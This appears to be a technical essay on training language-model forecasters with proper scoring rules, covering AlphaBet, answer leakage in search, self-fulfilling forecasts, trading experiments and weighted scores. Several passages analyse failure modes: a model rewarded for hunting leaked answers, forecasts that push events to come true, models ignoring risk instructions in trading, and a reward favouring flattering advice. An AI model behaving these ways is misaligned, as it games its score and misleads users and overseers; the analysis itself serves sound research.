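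In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the environment to train GLM-4.5-Air, an open model released in July 2025. They trained it on 1,028 events with forecast dates after its release, so it could not have memorised the results. The model makes sixteen separate attempts for each event and date. In each attempt it writes a query, sees short extracts from five articles, opens some of them, perhaps calculates how often similar events have happened, and searches again. It can make up to 200 tool calls before it gives a probability for each possible answer.

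The reward for an attempt is

R = −Brier score + (a − 1) + 0.5 × (t − 1),

where a is the share of formatting checks that the answer passes and t is the share of tool calls that name a tool which exists. Both penalties disappear when the output is valid, and nothing in the reward judges whether a search was sensible. The trainer applies the usual adjustment to every word the model wrote in the attempt, including its queries and programs. A query that tends to lead to better forecasts therefore becomes more frequent, in the same way as a good probability does.

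Ye and colleagues show that this reward pays for two different skills. Suppose the news archive contains a report on the winter's snow. In half of all years the snow is heavy and the chance of a flood is 0.50, and in the other half it is light and the chance is 0.10. A forecaster that never finds the report can do no better than 0.30. It is then off by 0.20 in either kind of year, which costs 0.20² = 0.04 in expected Brier score (on the simple scale, for a single event). This is the information gap. If the forecaster also says 0.40 when its evidence supports 0.30, it loses another 0.10² = 0.01, the reporting gap. In general,

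expected shortfall = E[(q − h)²] + E[(h − p)²],

where q is the probability that the whole archive supports on that date, h is the probability that the evidence the forecaster found supports, p is its report, and E is the average over questions. The reward never shows which gap caused a poor score, but closing either one raises it. The proof assumes that the model can't affect the archive or the result.

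The next table gives Brier scores on 230 later events from Forecast-Dojo and on 343 questions from FutureX, another forecasting benchmark.

| Model | Forecast-Dojo | FutureX |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.731 | 0.612 |
| AlphaBet, trained on one date per event | 0.668 | 0.540 |
| AlphaBet, with notes carried between dates | 0.630 | 0.545 |
| AlphaBet, without notes | 0.626 | 0.528 |
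| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 0.624 | 0.497 |

Training on several dates per event helped most when the event was still far off. Compared with training on one date, it improved the Brier score by 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks ahead and by 0.017 for those made in the last three days. AlphaBet still trailed the market on Forecast-Dojo, with an average log score 0.399 lower. This means it typically gave the eventual result about two thirds of the probability that the market did.

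To separate gains in finding evidence from gains in weighing it, Ye and colleagues froze the articles that each model had collected and had both models forecast from each set. The untrained model scored 0.702 on its own articles. AlphaBet improved on that, scoring 0.642 on the same articles and 0.628 on its own. So 0.060 of the 0.074 improvement came from weighing evidence better, and only 0.014 from finding better evidence. The gain from searching was small but real, since two other companies' models also forecast slightly better from AlphaBet's articles than from the untrained model's.

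In the version with notes, the model writes a summary on one date and reads it on the next. Each forecast earns its own reward, and the reward for a later forecast is not credited to the notes that helped produce it. The notes did not improve the forecasts, and Ye and colleagues suggest the missing credit as a plausible reason. They propose passing credit back across dates in future work.

This unfinished engineering also limits how far ahead training teaches the model to plan. Each reward currently credits only the research done for one date, though that can include as many as 200 tool calls. Extending credit across dates would do little harm when the events are already settled, because early notes can only improve the model's own later forecasts. On open questions, it could reward an early forecast for pushing events in a direction that makes later forecasts easy.

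### When the update breaks honesty

A strictly proper score rewards honest forecasts, but the training method can distort it. Bereket and Leskovec showed in 2025 that dividing rewards by their spread within each group of answers to the same question can make forecasts overconfident. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues at first used this method.

Suppose the true chance of a flood is 0.30 and the model's answers are 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40. The Brier scores of these answers have a standard deviation of 0.049 if the spring is dry and 0.114 if it floods. Dividing the scores by their standard deviation therefore magnifies the differences between them more than twice as much in a dry spring as in a flood. The table shows how this changes the average reward.

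| Stated probability | Average reward relative to the group | The same, after dividing by the spread |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | −0.003 | +0.43 |
| 0.30 | +0.007 | +0.11 |
| 0.40 | −0.003 | −0.54 |

Without the division, the honest answer does best. With it, training favours 0.20.

The second proposition in AlphaBet's paper gives the probability that the distorted update pushes forecasts towards when the group of answers is large. Each possible result's probability is its true chance divided by the standard deviation of the rewards under that result, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. (The formula also includes a tiny constant to prevent division by zero.) Here 0.30 ÷ 0.114 is about 2.6 and 0.70 ÷ 0.049 is about 14.2, so the target is 2.6 ÷ 16.8, or about 0.16. Once the answers have moved to around 0.16, the same calculation gives a target of about 0.08, so the forecasts keep sliding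 towards zero.

With more than two possible answers, dividing rewards by their spread within the group can also flatten the probabilities or shift probability from one answer to another. Training still favors honest probabilities only if that spread is the same for every outcome. Subtracting the group's average reward doesn't cause this distortion, because it shrinks the expected update without changing its direction.

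Ye and colleagues tested this by training with and without the division. After the same amount of training on the Brier score, the model trained with it scored 0.763 on Forecast-Dojo, no better than the untrained model, and the one trained without it scored 0.673. The two models did not differ significantly in how often their top choice was right, so a developer who watched only that measure would have missed the problem. A promise to reward accuracy is therefore incomplete unless it also covers how the update uses the reward.

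Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, go further, saying that rewarding forecasts against single results makes calibration worse in practice. They trained a model to give win probabilities during American football games. A single game's result was too noisy a target, and the training updates corrupted the model's written reasoning. They replaced the result with the share of past games won from similar positions and stopped the updates from changing the reasoning. The model then matched the betting market's calibration. Their general claim is too strong, since Turtel and colleagues halved a model's calibration error by rewarding single results. The method used for football also needs many similar past cases, which don't exist for a one-off decision about tariffs.

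### What a settled question rules out

AlphaBet arguably stays on the safe side of the line because its training events are already settled, its search tools read stored articles, and its programs run without network access, so nothing it does can change a result. The team also chose which version to keep based on its forecasts for 80 other settled events, and Bengio and colleagues allow selection on a fixed record.

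AlphaBet has arguably crossed the line because its training teaches it to pursue a goal, even if that goal is a good probability and the model can act only on an archive. For every forecast, it takes a series of actions that matter only for what they make possible later, and training reinforces the series that end in a high score. Scientist AI leaves the searching to ordinary code that people can audit, whereas AlphaBet's learned model does the searching itself. Habits from a sealed archive can also carry over to open tools, as the independent developer's live trial showed. If a company later connects the same model to email or a trading account, its earlier training will have included no penalty for using them to make a forecast come true.

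The first side is right about the reward itself. The second side worries about a change in behaviour that Ye and colleagues did not try to measure, since they tested only forecasts. Such a change would also be hard to attribute to the accuracy reward, because GLM-4.5-Air's makers had already developed it for work with tools. A useful experiment would give the model tools that can affect an event and compare how often, before and after forecasting training, it uses them to improve its score.

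Meanwhile, a cautious developer could keep most of the benefit without rewarding any searches. In the exchange of articles, the untrained model did the research and AlphaBet only read the results, and this combination achieved about four fifths of the gain. The two jobs should probably go to separate models. When Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air with OpenForecaster's method and then let it search for itself, it made 8.3 tool calls per forecast, down from 12.4 before training. Its Brier score on Forecast-Dojo was 0.765, worse than the untrained model's 0.731, although it did better than the untrained model on FutureX. (Part of the loss may come from its output format, which gives a probability for only one answer and leaves the scorer to spread the rest evenly.)

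### Searching for the answer

A forecaster can't influence an event that has already been settled, but an agent that searches may find the answer. Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *FORECASTGYM*, measured how easily this happens. They recorded what commercial search services returned while prediction-market questions were still open. Once the questions were settled, they repeated the searches for 60 of them, limiting the services to pages published before the original date. A language model that knew the outcomes then judged whether the pages revealed them.

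| Search results | Questions whose result the pages all but stated | Brier score of forecasts made from them |
|---|---|---|
| Tavily, recorded while questions were open | 10% | 0.224 |
| Serper, repeated later with a date filter | 43% | 0.194 |
| Tavily, repeated later with a date filter | 60% | 0.137 |
| Exa, repeated later with a date filter | 92% | 0.080 |

The 10% for the original searches is mostly false alarms and facts that were already public, so it roughly indicates the judge's error. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash made the forecasts. Market prices for the whole set of questions scored 0.176 at the last date before the event, and the model scored far better with Exa's leaky pages.

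Date filters fail because web pages have unreliable dates. Only 36.8% of the documents that Tao and colleagues collected had a date, and Exa's filter let undated pages through. Some pages keep their original date when their content changes. For example, a preview of a football match can become a report of the final score at the same address.

Tao and colleagues did not train a model, and the searches were fixed in advance, so the model came across these leaks without searching for them. An accuracy reward would reward a model for searching for them. In the snow example, finding the report improves the expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.17, while finding a news story about the flood improves it to zero. Training would therefore reinforce finding the story about five times as strongly as finding the report. OpenForecaster's developers saw a mild version of this problem when about 40% of their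 automatically written training examples at first contained the answer. Training on those examples could make the model a worse forecaster.

This failure does not involve influencing the world, so a consequence-invariant process would permit it. It still teaches the model to look for the trainer's answer key, which is undesirable in a forecaster and earns nothing when the question is still open. The accuracy reward therefore also has a loophole, though a much narrower one than rewards for profit or approval have.

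AlphaBet's environment prevents most leaks of later information. The search program removes later articles before it ranks the rest, the model can open only articles that its own searches returned, and the builders excluded question dates on which the evidence already disclosed the result. But an article's date usually comes from the publisher, so a page edited after publication but before the archive saved it could contain later news under an earlier date.

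The exchange of articles also tests whether AlphaBet learned to find leaked results. If it had, its articles would have greatly helped every model that read them, as Exa's pages helped Gemini, but they improved the other companies' models by only 0.011 and 0.012. AlphaBet also trails the market, which a forecaster that had the answers would not do. Leaks may have helped both the untrained and trained models, but training on this archive does not seem to have taught AlphaBet to find them.

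### Training on open questions

Training on events that have not happened yet eliminates answer leakage. *FutureWorld* does this in a daily cycle. Its system collects about 2,000 possible questions from 72 websites and keeps 500 about events due to be settled the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall between 84 and 85°F. At 20:00 the model searches the web at least once for each question and gives a probability, and the system stores the whole attempt. At 20:30 the next day, the system looks up the results, computes the rewards and updates the model. Three open models improved in accuracy, probability scores and calibration over successive rounds.

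But a forecast can still affect an open question, as in the earlier example of the bank run. Take the extreme case, in which people respond to a published forecast so that the event happens with exactly the probability p that it states. The expected Brier score is then

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

The expected Brier score is 0.25 at p = 0.50, 0.09 at 0.90 and zero at 0 or 1. Every forecast is honest and perfectly calibrated, because the event's probability becomes whatever the forecaster announces. The score still favours certainty, so the best strategy is to announce that the event will definitely happen or definitely won't, and let people make it true. The proof that a strictly proper score rewards honesty assumes that the forecast does not affect the event's probability.

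Real forecasts have much less influence, and the distortion shrinks with it. Suppose a small party would win a seat with probability 0.30 if nobody published a forecast, and that a forecast p changes this to

(1 − k) × 0.30 + k × p,

where k measures how strongly voters follow it. The table shows the forecast with the best expected Brier score.

| Influence k | Best forecast | Actual chance after publication |
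|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.01 | 0.298 | 0.300 |
| 0.10 | 0.275 | 0.298 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.275 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.18 |

At an influence of 0.01, the incentive to mislead is too small to matter, and the noise in single results would probably keep the forecaster from ever learning it in training. At 0.25, the forecaster does best by understating the party's chances by a quarter or more, which loses the party votes. At 0.40, it does best by saying that the party cannot win. Forecasts don't affect the temperature in Dallas, but a widely read forecaster could have this much influence on a bank run or a close nomination.

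FutureWorld's setup is near the top of this table. It stores forecasts until the results arrive, and if nobody reads them before then, k is zero. The model can then affect the world only through its searches, which could change the answers only to odd questions, such as how often people will look up a phrase. Training on secret live forecasts therefore avoids both leaked answers and self-fulfilling ones, although the rule of Bengio and colleagues would exclude it along with secret live tests.

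The danger returns if a company trains a model on forecasts that its customers have read. Crediting the model only for its latest forecast may not remove this danger. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied algorithms that change the data they later receive. They tested learners in a simple game in which one action gives more reward now and the other increases the reward in later rounds. A learner rewarded only for the current round should ignore the later gain. But some learners pursued it when the researchers added an outer training process that compared learners and built on the successful ones. Learners using a common reinforcement learning method sometimes did so even without the outer process.

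AlphaBet's separate reward for each date resembles the rule in that game. The rule would protect a company less if it also compared several versions on live results over many months and kept the best, because that comparison acts as the outer process. Krueger and colleagues found that moving learners between copies of the game fixed the problem, because no learner then benefited from a situation it had created. A forecasting company could do something similar by scoring each version only on questions where customers had seen no forecast, or one from a different version.

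That would mean giving up the most convenient data, since a company most wants its forecaster to do well on the questions its customers ask. Turtel and colleagues trained only on settled questions and say that feedback from deployed forecasts is "under active exploration".

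## Whether accurate forecasts with a separate decision step can compete

A developer who wants forecasts to be both honest and useful can reward the forecaster only for accuracy during training and apply the user's costs in a separate decision step. The town and its neighbour can then use the same forecaster, with a threshold of 0.20 for the town and 0.50 for its neighbour. If the town's costs change, it can change its threshold without retraining the forecaster.

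If forecasts are perfect, using a separate decision step loses nothing. If they are imperfect, a system trained on payoffs might make its errors where they do less harm, as the theory of misspecified models predicts. Most of the evidence on whether that matters comes from trading, because every bet has a price, a result and a profit or loss. A trader's decision step involves more than the town's, since it includes choosing which bets to make, how much to stake on each and when to stop.

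### Profits from a less accurate forecaster

In 2025, Turtel and colleagues simulated trades with the model they had trained on the Brier score. For each of 1,265 test questions, the simulation compared the model's forecast with the latest Polymarket price. If the forecast was higher, it bought one share that paid $1 if the event happened, and if the forecast was lower, it bought one that paid $1 if the event did not happen. Each share cost one cent more than the quoted price, to allow for fees. The model made $52 on $433 of purchases, and OpenAI's o1, a much larger model without this training, made $39.

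The market was nevertheless more accurate than the model, with a Brier score of 0.151 against 0.190. The model could still profit because its errors differed from the market's. Nearly all of the profit came from questions that the market priced between 40% and 60%, where the model's bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. The model's bets did no better than chance when prices strongly favored one outcome.

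Luck could explain the gap between $52 and $39. If the prices were about right, the total profit from 1,265 such bets would have a standard deviation of about $14 (the square root of 1,265 × 0.151). If the two models took opposite sides on a quarter of the questions, the difference between their profits would have about the same standard deviation. The $52 itself is harder to attribute to luck, but it amounts to only 4 cents a share, so another 4 cents a share in trading costs would have eliminated it.

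*TimeSeek* (2026) found a similar pattern in a test of ten language models. On markets priced near 50%, seven of the ten had better Brier scores than the market, and the best, a Claude model, cut the market's error by about 30%. Over all questions, even the best pair of models did worse than the market. Prices near 50% are the easiest to improve on, because a price of 0.50 gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever the outcome. They may also be the prices at which a decision step should allow bets.

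Lightning Rod Labs, which employs Turtel, has since tested a newer forecasting model on open questions, where answers can't leak. *Foresight 32B beats frontier LLMs on live Polymarket predictions* reports that the model led the other language models tested on Brier score, calibration and profit. This is a seller's claim about its own product, but it gives no sign that accuracy and profit diverge.

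### One set of forecasts, five trading rules

Wang and colleagues tested the decision step directly by replaying 59 buy decisions their agent had made on Polymarket. They applied five trading rules to the same probabilities and prices.

| Rule | Trades | Brier score on those trades | Return on money staked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet $10 whenever the forecast beats the price | 58 | 0.329 | −10.7% |
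| Same bets, with stakes in proportion to the gap | 58 | 0.329 | −55.5% |
| Bet $10 if the gap exceeds 5 percentage points | 48 | 0.302 | −9.3% |
| Full set of filters, $10 bets | 42 | 0.258 | −4.7% |
| Full set of filters, a quarter of the Kelly stake | 42 | 0.258 | +15.9% |

The filters rejected bets when prices were out of date, the model had little confidence, the market had too few buyers and sellers, or the agent already had too much money on the same event. The same forecasts produced returns ranging from −55.5% to 16%. The stakes caused the large loss, but a developer who saw only that result might conclude that accuracy training had failed and add profit to the reward.

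However, these forecasts were poor, and even the 42 that passed the filters scored slightly worse than always answering 0.50. A profit from such forecasts looks unreliable, and some positions were still open when Wang and colleagues valued them. When they added 90 earlier trades and staked $10 on each, the return was 5.9%, but the margin of error included zero. The experiment is good evidence that badly chosen stakes can ruin a trader, but weaker evidence that choosing stakes well can make poor forecasts profitable.

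Staking in proportion to the gap between the forecast and the market price did worst because a weak forecaster's largest disagreements with the market are often its largest mistakes. In one case, the market gave a 65.4% chance that crude oil would reach $100 by the end of March, and the agent gave 18%. A quarter-Kelly stake on "no" came to 18% of the agent's money. If the agent's past record showed that the best estimate gave its forecast a weight of 0.2 and the price a weight of 0.8, the estimated chance of "no" would be 44% instead of 82%, and the same rule would stake under 4%. The decision step can make this correction from past results without changing the forecast.

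*Ordinal Gates, Cardinal Bets* (2026) applied a related correction to nine openly available language models, which predicted whether securities would rise or fall and stated their confidence. A model with 90% confidence would normally take a large position, but if it had been right only 55% of the time at that confidence, the corrected rule would make the position an eighth as large. The system that matched confidence to position size lowered the portfolios' average volatility (how much their value swings) from 9.9% to 8.3%. Smaller positions reduce volatility even if they are no better chosen, so this result shows more caution but not necessarily more profit.

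Another reason to keep the decision step in ordinary code is that language models may ignore risk limits. *Prediction Arena* (Wang et al., 2026) let models trade with real money and control the whole process. It reports that all six models on Kalshi, each starting with $10,000, lost between 16% and 31% in 57 days. The models often ignored the risk instructions in their prompts, and only the limits written into the software held, such as a cap of 15% of the money on any one market.

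### Losses that say little about accuracy

Some results that researchers cite as evidence of a gap between accuracy and profit don't measure accuracy. For example, *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) replayed four Kalshi events from January 2026: a Bitcoin price, a New York temperature and two American football outcomes. A small OpenAI model started with $1,000 per event and could trade every five minutes. It lost $110.62 in total, while a simple rule that bought after unusual price falls and sold after unusual rises gained $66.68.

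The experiment did not score any probability forecasts from the model. The model lost about 5.3 cents per contract, slightly less than the 6.2 cents lost by a trader that bet at random, but it lost far more in total because it traded 25 times as many contracts. The profitable rule made no forecast about the events, and $64.10 of its gain came from the Bitcoin market. With only four events, the experiment mainly shows that frequent trading is expensive.

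In *The Losing Winner*, Jang, Kim and Zhang (2025) trained a small language model for a kind of accuracy. The model predicted whether Bitcoin would rise, fall or stay roughly level the next day, and received a reward of 1 for the right class and 0 for a wrong one. The trained model was right more often than the untrained one but earned less in simulated trading. Wang and colleagues report a return of −14.8% for the most accurate version.

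Jang and colleagues concluded that the reward should match risk-adjusted profit. Their result is equally consistent with training a forecaster on a proper score and leaving trades to a separate decision step, because a right-or-wrong reward isn't a proper score and their model gave no probabilities. Suppose a trader is right on 60% of days and gains 1% each time, but loses 2% on the other 40%. The trader loses 0.2% a day on average. A decision step could avoid those trades if it had the probability of each size of price change. A forecaster can learn those probabilities from a proper score, with no profit in the reward.

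### Forecasts that know less than the price

*PolyBench* (Cheng, Liu and Long, 2026) is a larger test, covering 38,666 Polymarket markets and giving seven language models the news and the current offers to buy and sell. Wang and colleagues report that most of the models lost money once the simulation used realistic prices, even when their forecasts were confident.

ForecastGym helps explain such losses because it measures accuracy and trading on the same questions. Tao and colleagues gave four models search results that the team had recorded while the questions were open. They simulated trades with a simple rule, which bought $1 of whichever side the model favoured if its forecast differed from the price by more than 0.05. The simulation charged Kalshi's fee and half the gap between the buying and selling prices.

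When the rule sold two days later, all four models lost between 10.9 and 13.8 cents per dollar, and three of the losses were statistically significant. Prices tended to move away from the model's forecast. When the rule held the bets until the questions settled, the models lost between 3.7 and 5.7 cents per dollar, too little to distinguish from zero with so few questions. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash also chose its own trades while seeing the market prices. Its disagreement with the market shrank by about half, and it still made no significant profit.

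The decision step was crude, but a better one would have helped little, because across the full set of questions the models' forecasts added almost no information to the market price. Tao and colleagues mixed the average of the four models' forecasts with the market price. The market alone had a Brier score of 0.199, a mixture with 20% weight on the models scored 0.200, and one with 50% scored 0.205. The score is a quadratic function of the weight, and these three results imply that the best weight on the models is close to zero.

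The average of the four models' forecasts was as well calibrated as the market, but only about half as good at giving different probabilities to questions that ended differently. Where the models trailed the market badly, missing public information explained nearly three times as much of the gap as misreading information did. For example, every search service returned projections of at most 46,000 first-week sales for one album. The market gave a 99% chance of more than 50,000, and the album sold 61,000.

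A profit reward would not have supplied the missing sales figures. Training a model that does its own searching with an accuracy reward encourages it to find them, as AlphaBet's training did to a small extent. The decision step can also show where more research could help. If the town's first forecast is 0.03 or 0.80, more research is unlikely to change what it should do, but at 0.18 another hour of searching could be worthwhile. The developer can use more computation on such questions without changing the forecaster's reward.

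Trading is also an unusually hard test because a trader has to beat other people's forecasts and pay for each trade, while the town only has to do better than it would without a forecast.

### When payoffs change the stated probability

A decision step works only if the model gives the same probability whatever the stakes. Yamin and colleagues tested six small Gemma and Qwen models, with about 2 to 12 billion parameters, and found that their probabilities often changed with the stakes.

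Yamin and colleagues built 200 cases from 20 public datasets on subjects such as medicine, finance and equipment failure. Each model first read only the evidence and gave a probability five times, and they used the average as its reference belief. In a fresh conversation, the model then saw the same evidence with a decision to make, and gave both a probability and an action. They varied the costs so that the right threshold for acting ranged from 0.091 to 0.909. They also described each decision in eight ways, including as an insurance purchase, a bet, a trade and a choice between a certain and an uncertain payment. The model's probability should have stayed the same throughout, since the evidence did not change.

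Language models give somewhat different answers each time, so some movement means nothing. Yamin and colleagues estimated how large the average shift would be from this random variation alone:

floor = √(2/π) × √(σ_C² + σ_A²/5).

σ_C is the spread of the probabilities that a model gives when it repeats the same decision question, and σ_A is the spread when it repeats the question about the evidence alone. The division by 5 reflects the five answers in the reference belief. They then removed the floor from the measured shift:

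excess shift = √(measured shift² − floor²).

For example, if both spreads were 0.08, the floor would be 0.07. A measured shift of 0.21 would then leave an excess of about 0.20.

The excess shift was between 0.16 and 0.24 when the untrained models answered directly, and between 0.10 and 0.27 when they reasoned first or saw a worked example. A shift of 0.20 could move the town's forecast from 0.30 to 0.10 and leave its goods in the water. The measure ignores direction, so it does not show whether high stakes raise or lower the models' forecasts. When they answered directly, the models also chose an action that contradicted the probability in the same answer between a quarter and a half of the time. The largest models did this almost as often as the smallest.

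Yamin and colleagues then trained each model on examples that paired its own reference belief with the action that had the lowest expected cost given that belief. The examples never included actual outcomes, so the training taught consistency rather than accuracy. In the short-answer version, the excess shift fell to between 0.02 and 0.12. The training carried over fairly well to new subjects, though beliefs shifted two to three times as much on those as on familiar ones.

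New kinds of payoff were harder. When the test described costs in a way unlike anything in training, the models that gave short answers still contradicted their own probabilities in 16% to 43% of cases. After training to write out the calculation, the three best models had error rates below 2% on familiar descriptions, but on unfamiliar ones, three of the six models did worse than when they had reasoned without training.

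In another test, half of the cases replaced at least one cost with an irrelevant detail. In those cases, the models should have given a probability and declined to choose an action. Without training or a chance to reason first, the models correctly recognised what information they had only 11% to 43% of the time. When one trained model checked for missing costs and passed complete cases to a second trained model, the pair got between 88% and 99% right for five of the six models. A single model trained to do both jobs made worse decisions.

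These results are a good argument for separating the forecast from the decision. A program that has the forecast and both costs never miscalculates the threshold, and a forecaster that isn't given the costs can't adjust its forecast to them. A language model may still have to read the costs from a user's description and notice if one is missing, but a developer can train that skill without rewarding the consequences of its forecasts. However, the models were small, and Yamin and colleagues note that earlier tests found the most capable models fairly but not perfectly consistent.

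### Weighting the probabilities that matter

A developer can also build users' costs into the score itself without making honesty a worse strategy. Take a user with a threshold q, and scale the costs so that acting needlessly costs q and failing to act costs 1 − q. If the event happens, a forecast of p fails every user whose threshold is above p, because they did not act. If it doesn't happen, the forecast fails every user whose threshold is below p. The developer chooses a weight w(q) for each threshold and adds up the costs:

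loss if the event happens = ∫ from p to 1 of (1 − q) w(q) dq,

loss if it does not = ∫ from 0 to p of q w(q) dq.

An honest forecast is best for each of these users, so it is also best for the total. If every threshold has some weight, the score is strictly proper, because a dishonest forecast lowers the expected payoff of users whose thresholds lie between it and the honest forecast. Equal weights give the Brier score (up to a constant), so adding the town's payoff to that score puts extra weight on the single threshold 0.20.

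The choice of weights changes how heavily a score penalizes each error. In the earlier example, where the true chance was 0.25, model B's forecast of 0.45 had about eight times the expected excess Brier loss of model A's 0.18, even though B led the town to the better decision. A score called Beta(2,8) puts most of its weight on low thresholds, peaking at 0.125. On that score, the expected excess loss is about 0.007 for A and 0.020 for B, a ratio of less than three. A is still ahead because the score also gives weight to thresholds of 0.30 and 0.40, where B's forecast leads to the wrong decision. Only a score with much more of its weight close to 0.20 would put B first.

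In August 2026, Turtel and colleagues, including the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, trained the language model GPT-OSS-120B with each of five strictly proper scores as the reward, keeping the questions, number of training steps and settings the same. The spherical score divides the probability given to the actual result by the length of the forecast vector, √(p² + (1 − p)²). The Beta(8,8) score puts most of its weight on probabilities near 0.50. The table gives results on 965 later questions. The ranking column shows the chance that a question that resolved to yes had a higher forecast than one that resolved to no.

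| Reward in training | Log score (higher is better) | Brier score | Calibration error | Ranking | Average length of answer (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | −0.513 | 0.1653 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 454 |
| Brier | −0.519 | 0.1648 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | −0.527 | 0.1680 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | −0.522 | 0.1677 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | −0.554 | 0.1731 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 2,692 |
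| No training | −0.559 | 0.1861 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 663 |

All five rewards improved the Brier score, and four of them finished within 0.0032 of one another, so Beta(2,8) sacrificed little general accuracy. Beta(8,8) was clearly the worst, perhaps because most of these events were unlikely and it gives little reward for distinguishing a 5% chance from a 15% one. The model trained with Beta(8,8) also wrote about seven times as much as the one trained with the spherical reward, so the five models did not use the same amount of computation.

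The similar scores came from different improvements. Turtel and colleagues used a statistical model to split each improvement into less bias (forecasts that are too high or too low overall), more information and less random noise. Training on the Brier score added the most information, and training on the log score removed the most noise. Noise should matter more to the town, which acts on a single forecast, than to someone who averages many forecasts, because averaging reduces noise.

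The main comparison had only one training run for each reward, so chance may explain some of the differences. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier runs three times, the small gaps in overall accuracy changed from run to run, but the contrast between information and noise remained. The measures in the table also combine forecasts at every probability, so they can't show whether Beta(2,8) saved money for people with low thresholds, which would be the reason to use it.

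### One forecaster for many users

A weighted score still requires the developer to guess which thresholds matter. Theoretical computer scientists have sought a single predictor that works well for users whose loss functions the developer never learns. In 2021, Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues called such a predictor an omnipredictor. It is compared with a chosen set of simpler rules. For every user in a broad family, acting on its predictions must lead to about as little loss as following whichever of those rules is best for that user.

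Ordinary calibration does not guarantee that forecasts lead to good decisions. In the snow example, where the chance of a flood is 0.10, 0.10 or 0.70, a constant forecast of 0.30 is perfectly calibrated, but a town that follows it pays 2 every year. Protecting the goods only after heavy snow would cost (1 + 1 + 2) ÷ 3 = 1.33 a year on average. The neighbour, whose protection costs 5, would never act on a forecast of 0.30 and would lose 3 a year on average, while the same snow rule would cost it (1 + 1 + 5) ÷ 3 = 2.33.

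Calibration within groups fixes this. A forecaster that must be calibrated separately for years of light, medium and heavy snow has to give 0.10, 0.10 and 0.70. The town and the neighbour then both do as well as they would with the snow rule, even though training didn't use the costs of either. Gopalan and colleagues proved that a strong version of this property, calibration across a rich collection of overlapping groups, is enough to give an omnipredictor when the users' losses are convex and don't change too abruptly.

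This partly answers the argument from models that are too simple. The most accurate straight line gave forecasts of 0.00, 0.30 and 0.60, which cost the town 1.67 a year. Replacing each forecast with how often floods had followed it would change them to 0.10, 0.10 and 0.70 and cut the town's cost to 1.33. Training the line on the town's costs saved as much, but only by giving forecasts that would mislead other users.

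A weaker property is decision calibration, which Zhao, Kim and colleagues proposed in 2021. It requires the loss a user expects from the forecasts to match the user's actual loss on average. The constant forecast of 0.30 meets this requirement for the town, whose expected and actual average losses are both 2. The town can therefore trust its budget, but a better forecast may exist. Decision calibration is most useful when an event has many possible results, because checking every predicted probability would then take an impractical amount of data. Checking the losses from the few actions that users choose between takes far less.

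Both properties need many similar past cases. A developer could group a language model's forecasts by subject and by how far ahead they look, and correct them within each group. A question about one treaty may have too few similar past cases for this. An omnipredictor's guarantee also covers only the rules in the chosen set, so it doesn't prove that an accuracy-trained forecaster would match a large language model trained on one user's payoffs.

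### Profit against accuracy on the same data

The direct test would train two copies of one language model on the same questions, one for profit and one on a proper score, and compare the results using the same decision step. None of the trading experiments above did this. The experiment with five rewards has the right design, but all five were proper scores.

The researchers would have to choose the profit reward carefully, because growth in log wealth under full Kelly stakes would produce the same training as the log score and make the comparison pointless. Profit on a fixed stake is a real alternative, and it might teach the model to concentrate on cases where the market is wrong. The test should also include a copy trained on the Brier score plus that profit, since honest forecasts would still maximise its reward.

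If the two copies took opposite sides on a quarter of the questions, the test would need roughly 6,000 questions to detect a difference of one cent per share with reasonable confidence. That is nearly five times as many as in the 2025 simulation.

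## Whether an accuracy-only commitment can be checked and kept

A forecasting company that promises to train its model only on a strictly proper score could keep that promise and still let customers' approval or traders' profits shape the model. Either could influence which training questions the company picks, what it counts as the answer, how it compares finished versions, and any further training before release.

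The damage from these choices depends on whether training still favours honest forecasts and remains consequence-invariant.

| Where usefulness enters | Known case | Is honesty still the best strategy? | Consequence-invariant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about people's own choices, answered from past records | An independent developer | Yes | Yes |
| The same questions, when people read the forecast before choosing | No clear case | No | No |
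| Predicting users' satisfaction with the model's own advice | A proposal | For the prediction, but not for the advice | No |
| A grade for written reasoning | An independent developer | Only if the grade ignores the forecast | Arguably not |
| Past market prices as the target | Levy's experiments | Only where prices are right | Yes |
| Choosing versions by trading profit | No clear case | Not reliably | Not if the trades are live |
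| Training on people's ratings afterwards | Most chat assistants | No | No |
| Retraining on events from after release | *FutureWorld* comes closest | Yes, if nobody read the forecasts | Only if the new run does not reward old forecasts |

### Questions, targets and graders

The independent developer who trained forecasters on a copy of the old internet added personal questions, such as "If I do X, will I regret it?", when training the last two versions. Those versions, which also trained on a wide mix of tournament questions, seemed to do best on later tournament questions. Personal questions let the model practice predicting what users want to know without changing how it is scored. If people made their choices and reported the results before the model saw the questions, its output can't change the answers.

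Accuracy becomes harder to check when people read a forecast before deciding, because a question about whether they will regret a plan resolves only if they go ahead. Suppose the evidence puts the chance of regret at 0.40, and the person drops the plan whenever the forecast exceeds 0.50. An honest forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24. A forecast of 0.60 leads the person to drop the plan, so the question never resolves and adds no error to the average. A company that tracked only resolved questions would see its model's average score improve as the model discouraged people from every plan whose outcome was hard to predict.

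The same developer suggests training a model to predict what a future user would have been happy with after following its advice. The stated loss could still be a Brier score on whether the user ends up satisfied. But the model would be forecasting the effects of its own advice, so it could improve its score by giving advice with predictable effects. If flattering advice satisfies 95% of users and franker advice satisfies 70%, honest forecasts have expected Brier scores of 0.0475 and 0.21 respectively. Lower scores are better, so the model would be rewarded for flattery. Training on advice that other people gave in the past would avoid this, because the model would not choose the advice.

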